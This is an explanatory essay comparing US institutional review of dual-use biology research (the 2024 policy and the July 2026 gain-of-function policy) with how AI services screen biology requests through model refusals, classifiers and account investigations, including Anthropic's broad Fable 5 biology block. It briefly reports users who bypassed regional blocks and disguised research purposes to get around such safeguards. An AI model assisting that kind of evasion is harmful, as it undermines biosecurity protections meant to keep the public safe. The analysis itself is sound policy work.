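# Dual-use biology decisions made by AI systems without institutional review

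## How dual-use review works and why an AI system cannot copy it

Dual-use research is done for a beneficial purpose, but its results or methods could also be used to cause harm. In biology, the standard examples are experiments on dangerous pathogens. Knowing what makes a virus spread helps people design vaccines, but it could also help someone start an outbreak. Over two decades, the United States built a system in which identifiable people review such experiments one project at a time, with a written proposal and weeks or months to consider it. AI models now receive questions from the same area of biology. The company offering the model has to allow or block each question in seconds, usually without knowing who is asking, where the work will take place or what safeguards the laboratory has.

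Dual-use research became a subject of public debate in 2011 and 2012 because of two projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They examined how H5N1 bird flu might come to spread through the air between mammals, using ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Until then, people had caught H5N1 from close contact with birds, and there were no confirmed cases of spread from person to person. An estimated 60% of patients died, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Defenders of the experiments argued that knowing how the virus might adapt would help with surveillance and vaccines. Critics worried that a modified virus might escape, or that someone else might use the published results to make one. Better containment reduces the risk of escape but not the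 danger of the information itself, which is the concern that applies to an AI service.

### Two decades of rules

Proposals for review predate the H5N1 dispute. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report, listed seven types of "experiments of concern", including making an infectious agent more lethal and rendering vaccines ineffective. Under its proposal, the biosafety committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA work at some 400 US institutions would have to approve such studies. The Council wanted channels through which scientists and government agencies could warn each other of problems, rather than a list of forbidden subjects.

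Binding rules came later. A March 2012 policy told federal agencies to review the research they funded for dual use research of concern (DURC), the subset whose misuse would do the most damage. A companion policy in 2014 required universities and other research institutions to do their own reviews. In its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy justified this requirement by saying that institutions know best what goes on in their own laboratories. The office limited the policy to 15 agents and seven categories of experiment because many institutions had never done this kind of review. It also left out experiments done purely on computers, despite two public comments in favor of including them.

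In October 2014 the same office paused federal money for selected experiments on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses, and in 2017 it published a framework under which departments could fund work on enhanced pandemic pathogens after an extra review. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Health and Human Services was the only department that ever set up such a review. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the two strands of oversight. An executive order overrode that policy in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect, and a stricter policy replaced it in July 2026. The 2024 policy is still the fullest description of case-by-case review that the US government has written, so it is the natural standard to compare an AI system with.

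### The two-part test and the review behind it

The 2024 policy covered two categories of research. Category 1 was dual use research of concern (DURC), and Category 2 was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). These are pathogens that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, to the point where they may threaten public health or national security. In either category, a project came up for review only if it involved an agent in scope and scientists could reasonably anticipate one of the listed outcomes.

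The Category 1 agents were mainly those whose possession federal law already regulates, together with most pathogens that need high-containment laboratories. The nine Category 1 outcomes included greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, and a pathogen that standard tests no longer detect. The U.S. government defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if people with the relevant expertise would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". Results that were technically possible but highly unlikely did not count.

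The principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads the project, applied this test first. Harvard University's *Determining Applicability of Dual Use Research of Concern*, for example, is a checklist of about a page and a half with a section of agents and a section of outcomes for each category. A PI who ticks a box in both sections of one category, not just one section, must contact the biosafety officer and submit the project for review. Filling in the form is nearly mechanical, and a computer program could do much of it from a good project description.

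The two boxes only open the door, however. A third condition asks whether someone could misapply the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat, and that judgement belonged to the institution and the funding agency. The procedure ran as follows:

1. The PI submits the proposal to the funding agency and notes that it may fall in scope.
2. The agency finishes its scientific merit review. If it is considering the project for funding, it notifies the institution.
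3. The institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five members, checks the PI's assessment and makes the risk judgement. The institution reports the result to the agency within 30 calendar days of that review.
4. For a project in scope, the IRE and the PI weigh risks against benefits and draft a plan to reduce the risks. The agency must have the plan within 90 days of the determination.
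5. The agency decides whether the benefits justify the risks, within a further 90 days "to the extent practicable". Category 2 projects also go to a review body at department level.

If both sides took all the time allowed, a project would wait about six months after the IRE's determination. The policy set no deadline for the IRE's deliberation, and Harvard University's *Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* says only that its committee meets "as needed".

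Finding a project in scope did not mean it had to stop. The U.S. government expected committee members to understand this, and most of the procedure concerned the conditions under which work could go ahead. For Category 2, reviewers also had to be satisfied that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and that the PI and institution had shown they could do the work safely. Nobody can tell from a description of the experiment whether the PI and institution meet that requirement, because it depends on the people and buildings involved.

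The process had weaknesses. It bound only institutions that received federal money, while the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Experts who had the full records also disagreed. Critics said the 2014 pause should have covered one NIH-funded coronavirus study in Wuhan. Others answered that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not enhanced it, and NIH reportedly agreed that the study fell outside the rules. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, found in January 2026 that the terms and definitions were still being debated, so a developer who copies the US categories into software also copies that uncertainty.

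### Why libraries never needed this

One could reasonably object that dual-use review should not concern a company that supplies information. Libraries and search engines have provided information about microbiology for decades without a committee approving readers' questions. The US rules applied to people who planned experiments and published the results, not to students reading textbooks. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that libraries do set some limits, but its example, rules for using public computers, is very different from judging a scientific project.

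The reply is that a model can fit its advice to one person's project, which a book cannot do. Someone who finds a general method in a book must work out alone how to apply it, whereas a model can take account of their plan, equipment and failed attempt, as a colleague would. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it said it had applied strict safeguards because models of that class could give malicious users help they could not get from other sources, such as search engines.

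That is a developer's assessment of its own product. It justifies scrutinizing requests where tailored advice adds something dangerous, but not blocking questions that any textbook answers. For those questions, the library comparison still holds, and a block hinders legitimate users while protecting very little.

### Three places where an AI service can decide

The model itself can refuse requests. Developers train it on examples of what to decline, and it applies this training to each new conversation. It has the request, the earlier messages and any attached files. It can also ask what the work is for, but it cannot check the reply. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that context inferred from the request or chat history comes entirely from the user, and an adversary can easily make it up. Whether a capable model refuses also depends on how its developers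 train it. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-sciences version of its GPT-5.5 model, not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, and relies mainly on controlling who may use it.

A separate classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or outputs and decides whether to let them through, can intervene regardless of what the model would have done. It works from the same text as the model, so it has the same blind spot, and it cannot ask questions. Some developers also check afterwards. Anthropic, for example, uses more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the safeguards.

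Staff who investigate accounts come last. They can look at behaviour over many conversations and at signs that no single message contains, such as an attempt to hide the user's location. McPhillips reported on five such cases for CNN in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The users had bypassed regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research, some of which may have involved gain-of-function work (experiments that give an organism new or enhanced abilities). Even with far more information than a classifier has, the company did not know whether these researchers were trying to make a deadly pathogen, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The model may also have already answered by the time staff investigate.

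### Whose definition of dual use

A developer could in principle adopt the US categories unchanged, and Anthropic's published rules come close to doing so for outcomes. The *Usage Policy* forbids users to modify, design or test biological or chemical agents to adjust their "lethality, transmissibility, virulence, environmental persistence, or resistance to detection or medical countermeasures". Most of the nine Category 1 outcomes have a counterpart in that list, although it does not name changes to host range. The rules that apply to all users do not mention DURC or PEPP. They also lack the other half of the US test, a list of agents, and have no step at which anyone weighs a project's benefits.

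The filter in front of Fable 5 uses yet another standard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes blocking requests that "we consider dual-use", and gives virology, toxicology and molecular design as examples. These are whole fields of study, whereas the 2024 US policy picked out combinations of agent and outcome. The post names no US category, and it describes the classifier's detailed rules without printing them. Under the 2024 policy, vaccine production and the development of antivirals for circulating human viruses did not typically count as Category 2 research, while Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

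OpenAI describes a conservative approach to dual-use cases on the page for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Before loosening them for an institution, it looks at the institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things. An institutional review entity (IRE) would want the same information, which a classifier cannot get from a prompt.

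### Six questions

Any arrangement for dual-use decisions, human or automated, has to settle who decides, what information they use, how much time they have, what options they have between yes and no, what follow-up happens, and who is accountable for mistakes.

Under the 2024 policy, people with relevant expertise made the decisions, and a committee member with a stake in the project had to step aside. In an AI service, staff write rules or choose training examples in advance, and software applies them. No person considers the individual case unless something later draws attention to the account.

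The gap between an AI service and a review committee is wider in information than in expertise. The committee had the proposal, could talk to the PI and knew the building. For the most dangerous agents, the government also keeps a register of those with access, which held 8,599 individuals and 226 entities in the 2023 figures from the Congressional Research Service. An AI service normally has a few paragraphs of text. The IRE also made its determination after merit review, while a scientist may well take an idea to a model before there is a proposal. An honest PI would have no approval to show at that point, even if the model could check one.

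More time alone would not fix this, because a classifier that spent a week on the same few paragraphs would still lack information about whose laboratory was involved.

An IRE could ask for a different method, stronger containment or limits on what researchers publish, rather than simply approve or reject the work. An AI service also has intermediate options. A model can answer in general terms, and Anthropic sends blocked Fable 5 requests to a less capable model. But these options only change the answer the user gets and place no conditions on the experiment.

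The policy required progress reports every year for Category 1 research and every six months for Category 2. If ongoing work came within the policy's scope, the PI had to stop it. At Harvard University, the PI must also secure the agents and wait for the IRE to approve the research again. An AI developer can monitor an account and close it, but it cannot take back advice already given and will rarely learn whether anyone carried out the experiment.

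A PI or institution that ignored the 2024 policy could lose federal funding, including money for other life-sciences research at the same institution. PIs could appeal an IRE's determination. Institutions had to publish their procedures but could keep individual cases private. With an AI service, the penalties that Anthropic lists fall on users, who may lose access if the company suspects a violation. Anthropic adds that a block is not in itself evidence of a violation, and that users in some fields may apply for adjusted safeguards. The 2024 policy did not hold developers responsible for answers that a model should have withheld. Its only passage on artificial intelligence was voluntary guidance encouraging research institutions to oversee computational work that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen.

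## The July 2026 US policy, step by step

Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", overrode the 2024 policy. President Trump signed it on May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to start. Research institutions had already prepared to follow the 2024 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace those rules. Meanwhile, federal agencies were to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and suspend it in the United States. The order's definition covered work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or helping it spread.

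NIH acted first. Two days after the order, it stopped accepting applications for such research and told grant holders to look for it in their own projects. The University of Maine's *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) describes a second notice, effective June 18, under which NIH would terminate or suspend funding. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that some antibody studies also had to stop.

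OSTP's deadline for a replacement policy fell in early September 2025, and the policy came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, and the government released it on July 28. It replaces the 2024 policy and the three older ones from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

### Seven outcomes and a second test

The new policy bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, in the United States or abroad. A project counts as DGOF research if it meets two tests. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

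1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting useful immunity to the agent, or making vaccines against it less effective;
3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
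7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Most of this list is old. The Fink report of 2004 listed seven similar experiments, as Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays on risky virology for the group Biosafety Now, notes with approval in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The main addition is mirror organisms, hypothetical engineered microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. In theory, they could threaten all life. Scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage, 虎嗅网 reports. The seventh outcome rules out recreating the 1918 influenza virus, which a team led by an NIH scientist recreated as recently as 2012, according to the same article.

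The second test is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include the uncontrolled spread of an agent that fills hospitals until the health system stops working properly, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Harm to national security or the environment also counts, as does an "information hazard", meaning harm from knowledge getting out. A footnote tells readers to weigh the possible benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures against these consequences. A project's benefits can therefore affect whether it meets the definition, before anyone carries out a formal risk-benefit analysis.

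The policy also prohibits a second category, international research of concern. This covers life-sciences research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by institutions or individuals on a list that the government has not yet published. Research in other countries with weak oversight can go ahead only after a risk assessment.

### From a list of agents to expert judgement

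Under the 2024 policy, the first test was whether a project involved an agent on a list. The new policy has no such list. The government calls this a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach", and its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can cause disease or other harm in any living thing, or spoil food, water or equipment. Read literally, that includes bread mould. The first test therefore now excludes almost nothing, and separating dangerous research from ordinary microbiology depends almost entirely on the second.

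A good argument for this is that lists go out of date, and a harmful experiment on an unlisted organism is still harmful. Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy's treatment of grey areas because no number of lists can cover everything biologists will come up with. The drawback is that it is harder to predict which research the policy covers. A PI could check a list in a few minutes, but judging whether research could have serious consequences for society takes knowledge of epidemiology, agriculture and security that few laboratories have.

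Scientists who want to know why a tuberculosis drug stops working, for example, may need to study bacteria that have become resistant to it, and conferring resistance is one of the seven outcomes. Tuberculosis kills people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Two reasonable reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the work could also have significant negative societal consequences, and the definitions don't resolve that disagreement.

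The policy also classifies projects by how likely they are to produce a listed outcome. Research with a "substantial risk" of one is DGOF research and cannot receive federal money. Research that "could potentially result in" one is potential DGOF research, which can receive federal money after review. The policy does not define "substantial" or give a probability that separates the two categories. The closest it comes to a standard is its definition of "has the potential", which requires that people with relevant scientific expertise "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". This wording is close to the 2024 standard for what scientists could reasonably anticipate, and it excludes the same remote possibilities.

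This definition helps separate potential DGOF research from everything below it, although its wording does not quite match the phrase it presumably explains. It does not help with the upper boundary. Two virologists might agree that an experiment has a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible but disagree about whether 10% is substantial, which determines whether the experiment is open to review or forbidden. ASM (2026), the professional society of US microbiologists, called the distinction "ambiguous as written" the day after the release.

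Making an AI system follow US policy is harder now than it was in 2024. Software is good at matching a request against named agents. Predicting what a group of experts would expect from an experiment is much harder. A capable model might do this well, but developers would have no official answers to check its predictions against until reviewers have decided some cases.

### How a proposal moves through review

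A PI applying for federal life-sciences money must first decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to the answer in writing. This applies to every proposal, including those from laboratories that have never worked with a dangerous pathogen. The PI must consider informational and "epistemic" risks as well as biological and physical ones, although the policy does not define epistemic risk.

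If the project may fall in either category, the PI takes it to the IRE before submitting it. As before, this committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to add people from the local community and from the biosafety committee. The IRE and the PI write an initial risk-benefit analysis together. This now happens before merit review rather than after it, so committees will spend time on proposals that never win funding, but reviewers should see obviously dangerous ideas earlier.

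Each institution must also appoint an official contact for DGOF research, who certifies that applications for federal funding are accurate and truthful. The institution separately attests that someone has evaluated each life-sciences proposal and that the PI's attestation is correct. A university's research office may handle a large number of proposals, and one official is unlikely to be able to examine the science in each, so the certification will probably depend on what PIs report.

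Staff at the funding agency review the attestations for all proposals under consideration and look for DGOF or potential DGOF research that the PI and institution missed. If a potential DGOF project is still under consideration, the agency asks for two longer documents, a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiments so that they do not become DGOF research, and it must include safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on who can enter the laboratory or obtain materials, and notice to journals before the researchers submit a manuscript.

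These documents go to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single panel for all federal funders. Its members are to come from more than a dozen fields, including molecular biology, clinical medicine, biosafety, law enforcement and ethics. Intelligence and defense agencies can share what they know, and the ITPRB can ask the institution for more information. The ITPRB should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and the funding agency then decides.

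A faster review, taking 30 days or less, is available for research that responds directly to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. Agency heads may request it only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. This condition is awkward because weighing benefits against risks is a large part of the review's purpose.

The drafting is also unclear about risk mitigation plans. Under the definitions, a risk mitigation plan is not a plan for allowing potential DGOF research to take place, yet the ITPRB reviews potential DGOF research and agencies may then fund it. The most likely reading is that the plan should change a borderline project so that it clearly falls outside the ban. If so, the ITPRB mainly has to decide whether the changes are good enough, and a project that cannot change without losing its scientific purpose will fail.

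### Six questions about the new process

The PI makes the first determination and has an interest in the answer. Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the IRE and the ITPRB, but the PI helps write both assessments that these bodies rely on. This is hard to avoid, because nobody else knows the experiment as well. The ITPRB has "independent" in its name, but the agencies that fund the research set it up. Reason (2025) noted that independent oversight outside the funding department, which biosafety advocates regard as ideal, would require an act of Congress. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress, would create a separate board within the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service.

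Reviewers see the proposal, the two risk assessments, and the names and affiliations of key personnel, including foreign collaborators. These personnel must disclose the support they receive from non-federal sources. A PI who changes the aims or the team during the project has to tell the agency.

Only the ITPRB has a time limit. PIs and IREs can take as long as they need, so the whole process could last well over 90 days.

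Instead of simply approving or rejecting a project, reviewers can use the mitigation plan to change the experiment, restrict access to the laboratory or set conditions on how the researchers share their results. The agency writes these measures into the terms of the award. Reviewers have no such middle option for DGOF research itself.

The IRE must check a funded project at least once a year. If the research may have become DGOF research, the PI must stop immediately and notify the institution's contact, the IRE and the agency within 24 hours. Projects that never went to the ITPRB also require continuous evaluation, because experiments can produce unplanned results.

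The ITPRB may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year at random, though the policy allows it to audit none. At the full 25%, a wrong attestation would have a one in four chance of being selected. If there were five wrong attestations in a year, the chance that the audit would miss all of them is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%. Auditing at that rate would meaningfully deter lying, but it would protect less well against honest mistakes, since auditors reading the same proposal may make the same mistake as the PI.

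Scientists and institutions that violate the policy can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. A violation by a researcher may count as a violation by the employer. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that false certifications could expose institutions to claims under the False Claims Act, the federal law against obtaining government money by fraud.

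Even an honest PI can face these penalties for failing to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research. Nobody faces a penalty for sending a harmless project to review, so PIs in doubt will tend to flag their work, and an institution with many grants at stake has an even stronger reason to be cautious. The government may want this, but it could leave the ITPRB with a long queue of projects that do not need its attention.

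The policy provides no appeal, whereas the 2024 policy gave PIs a right to appeal an IRE's determination. A PI who thinks the IRE or the ITPRB has misjudged a project can supply more information if asked, and presumably can revise the proposal and apply again. Agency guidance might restore some form of appeal.

### Research that stays on a computer

The policy is much less strict about computational biology. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". This exemption covers building models and software and using them to design new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that came out of computational work and would meet either definition. A federally funded team may design a more transmissible virus on a computer if no entity of concern takes part, but it may not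 use federal money to make the virus.

The exemption has limits besides the one on foreign entities. It means that purely computational research is not prohibited, but it does not put that research outside the policy's scope. The policy's definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics, and institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must evaluate all their life-sciences research against the DGOF definitions. A PI with a purely computational project would apparently still have to evaluate it and sign an attestation. The new policy has no equivalent of the 2024 policy's voluntary guidance on computational work.

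Drawing the line at physical creation is defensible because a computer file cannot infect anyone, most designs would not work, and a broader rule would cover a great deal of routine data analysis. However, someone else could obtain a design, and that person may have no federal grant, no IRE and no interest in signing an attestation. The government's definition of serious consequences also mentions information hazards. Under that definition, a sufficiently detailed design might be the most dangerous product of a project, but the policy would not stop anyone from producing it.

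Another check could come when someone orders the DNA. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that in June 2026, technology executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. The signatories warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. Executive Order 14292 had also directed OSTP to revise or replace the federal framework for such screening. Mandatory screening would cover people whom the funding policy does not, but it would still come after a model had given its advice.

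The policy makes only one commitment on AI. OSTP is to bring together a group from several agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including computational research. The policy sets no date for this, lists no members and requires no publication. It also gives the group no power to approve or stop a project.

AI companies have few duties under these rules. The policy binds PIs, research institutions and agencies through federal life-sciences funding. A company that conducts life-sciences research counts as a research institution, but without federal money it is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. Failure to do so may affect its later eligibility for federal funding and contracts. It is unclear whether answering a scientist's question about an experiment counts as research. According to a footnote, stopping DGOF research at all US entities would require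 legislation. An interagency working group is to explore options for privately funded work.

### What has happened since July

Most of the process does not exist yet. Counting from July 20, the main deadlines are as follows.

| Due | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 | Federal funding agencies | Set up the ITPRB |
| November 17, 2026 | Federal funding agencies | Issue guidance to research institutions |
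| November 17, 2026 | Four senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence | Establish the list of entities of concern |
| January 16, 2027 | Research institutions | Set up an IRE, appoint a contact and develop training |
| January 16, 2027 | Departments and agencies | Put the compliance terms into every life-sciences grant and contract |

As of October 7, 2026, there was no public sign that agencies had set up the ITPRB or issued the guidance, but none of these deadlines had passed. The first was 11 days away. In early September, NIH still listed the flagged projects as paused on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page and promised further details.

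Two of the policy's requirements are unclear. One passage gives agencies 180 days to issue implementation guidance, while another gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. NIH is working to the 120-day deadline, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy is also inconsistent about who needs an IRE. One passage requires it of institutions that propose or support research with the potential for DGOF, while another requires it of every institution that receives federal life-sciences money. Only the second version would require a small college with one grant in plant biology to have a committee of five experts.

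The delay matters most to the scientists whose work NIH paused in 2025. The suspension ends only when both the guidance and the ITPRB are in place. The flagged projects can then enter the new process. If the agencies meet the November deadline, the institution has its assessment ready on the first day, and the ITPRB takes its full 90 days, a project that stopped in June 2025 could receive a recommendation in mid-February 2027, about 20 months after it stopped.

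Institutions are also preparing for a change in biosafety policy. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on a draft that would extend the agency's rules for recombinant DNA to all biohazards, remove some requirements for low-risk work and strengthen the role of biosafety committees. Comments close on October 19. The draft concerns safe laboratory practice more than misuse, but the same university staff will often handle both.

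### How well institutional review has worked

The new process assumes that PIs and committees will recognize dangerous research and that a federal body will catch what they miss. There is little public evidence for either assumption. The 2024 procedure has no operating record because the executive order came the day before the procedure was due to take effect. Under the older policies, institutions could generally keep individual cases private, so outsiders cannot count how many determinations were wrong.

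By 2014, when the government was introducing institutional review, officials had checked a few hundred projects involving the 15 listed pathogens and found that a handful met the criteria for special attention, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*. If a handful means about five and a few hundred means about 300, that is less than 2%, even among projects that used the most dangerous agents. The share across all life-sciences research must be far smaller. PIs will sign a very large number of negative attestations, nearly all of them correct, and an auditor looking for the incorrect ones will read mostly harmless proposals.

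In the same article, Andrew Hebbeler of OSTP argued for local review on the grounds that scientists know their research best and that new concerns may arise as a study progresses, after the government has finished its own check. This is a sound argument for giving the PI the first and continuing responsibility, but it is not evidence that PIs exercise it well. The dispute over the Wuhan coronavirus study and GAO's January 2026 finding suggest that experts read the same terms differently. Rewriting the terms in broader language is unlikely to have resolved those differences.

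The 2025 suspension gives a rough indication of how officials apply a broad definition. Tuberculosis accounted for about half of the 40 projects, and 虎嗅网 reports concern that the pauses also affected antibody work with no direct link to a pathogen. Some of the tuberculosis studies may have involved changes that deserved a closer look. But if the definition was meant to identify experiments that could start a pandemic, it seems to have covered many others too. The new policy's second test might release some of these projects, and the ITPRB's decisions on them will help show how officials apply the new policy.

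Scientists who want tighter rules share some of these worries. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter control of risky pathogen research, said the "error bars" for how officials could implement the policy run from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, went further and told Reardon she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research. People had already complained in May 2025 that the executive order was vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, so the government had more than a year to respond.

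Others question the need for a ban or a new body. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said he would rather invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do such research safely. The consultant Brenna Doran asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what specific gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. A reasonable answer to her first question is that a single body should at least make decisions more consistent, because earlier policies left the final judgement to whichever agency or department wanted to fund the work. The policy lists fields of expertise for the members but doesn't say who would choose them.

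The government argues first that some experiments are too dangerous to conduct under any safeguards. According to Nextgov's summary, Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, set out three principles in the *Wall Street Journal*: some categories of research are too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for doing so. If a single accident could cause a pandemic, a review process that is right 99% of the time may not be good enough, and a ban is easier to defend than case-by-case approvals. The policy states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures.

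How much science the ban will prevent depends on which experiments it covers in practice. W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* in August that the United States needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. Wain-Hobson replied in *Headwinds and harm*, accusing them of confusing ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example of the dangerous kind helping to develop a diagnostic, drug or vaccine. His challenge is fair if the ban covers only experiments like the H5N1 studies of 2011. It is weaker if officials also label tuberculosis research as dangerous gain-of-function work, because the link between that research and new treatments is much easier to see.

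The ITPRB must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which should show how it decides what to recommend. The report need not cover projects that a PI wrongly declared harmless, or those that a PI abandoned before applying.

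## A classifier as the decision-maker: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It was the most capable model the company had offered to the general public, but it could answer almost no questions about biology. When users asked about biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, usually answered instead, as Anthropic told customers that day in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of approved partners.

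A classifier decides when to hand over a request, and no person reads it first. Anthropic said the safeguards for all subjects combined were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers every kind of user, so a biologist could still trigger them in nearly every session.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

On earlier models, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. The company said it went further with Claude Fable 5 because well-resourced groups might want the model's help with very risky research, and because the model had become better at real scientific work.

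The evidence for the second reason is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, as it did with many earlier models. It decided that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

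One exercise gave the strongest sign that the model might be close to CB-2. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three specialized in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that plans of this kind would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. The time saved is impressive, but the ranking is weaker evidence, because non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all six teams had been equally good.

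However, none of the five three-person teams that used the model to work out catastrophic scenarios produced a plan without critical gaps. Reviewers also found that the model rarely came up with original approaches and often continued with a plan after detecting a flaw in it.

Anthropic's launch announcement used an example from gene therapy, where harmless viruses called adeno-associated viruses (AAVs) carry treatments into cells. Anthropic tested whether models could predict which altered versions of an AAV's outer shell would assemble properly, and Mythos 5 beat a dedicated protein model without task-specific training. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward also beat that baseline, including Opus 4.8, the model that took over the blocked requests. Mythos 5 stood out mainly because it kept performing well when given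 potentially misleading training data. The case for a special block on Fable 5 therefore depends less on this skill than on the model's performance in long research tasks, which is harder to measure.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination on these risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that a later version of the model also stays below CB-2, but complained that it is unclear what score would put a model above CB-2. The July 2026 federal policy is similarly unclear about what counts as "substantial risk".

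Even a very capable model would not need such a broad block if a classifier could tell good purposes from bad ones. Anthropic argues that this is often difficult because legitimate research can involve the same steps as harmful work. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A sophisticated adversary can describe a dangerous task as legitimate research like this. Anthropic also cites the US intelligence community's view that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs.

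This is a good reason to be careful, although a classifier is only a partial defense against a state. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model itself. The classifier matters more against people who can only use the public service.

Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise classifier, but it says this would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing the model with a broad classifier let programmers and lawyers benefit immediately. Biologists could still use the older models, so they were little worse off than before the release, but they paid for a product that did not work in their own field.

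### From written rules to a blocked request

Anthropic starts building the classifier by writing a document it calls a constitution, whose rules separate content the classifier should block from content it should allow. (This is different from the constitution that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.) For the August 2026 version, staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules and describing harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would allow them. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.

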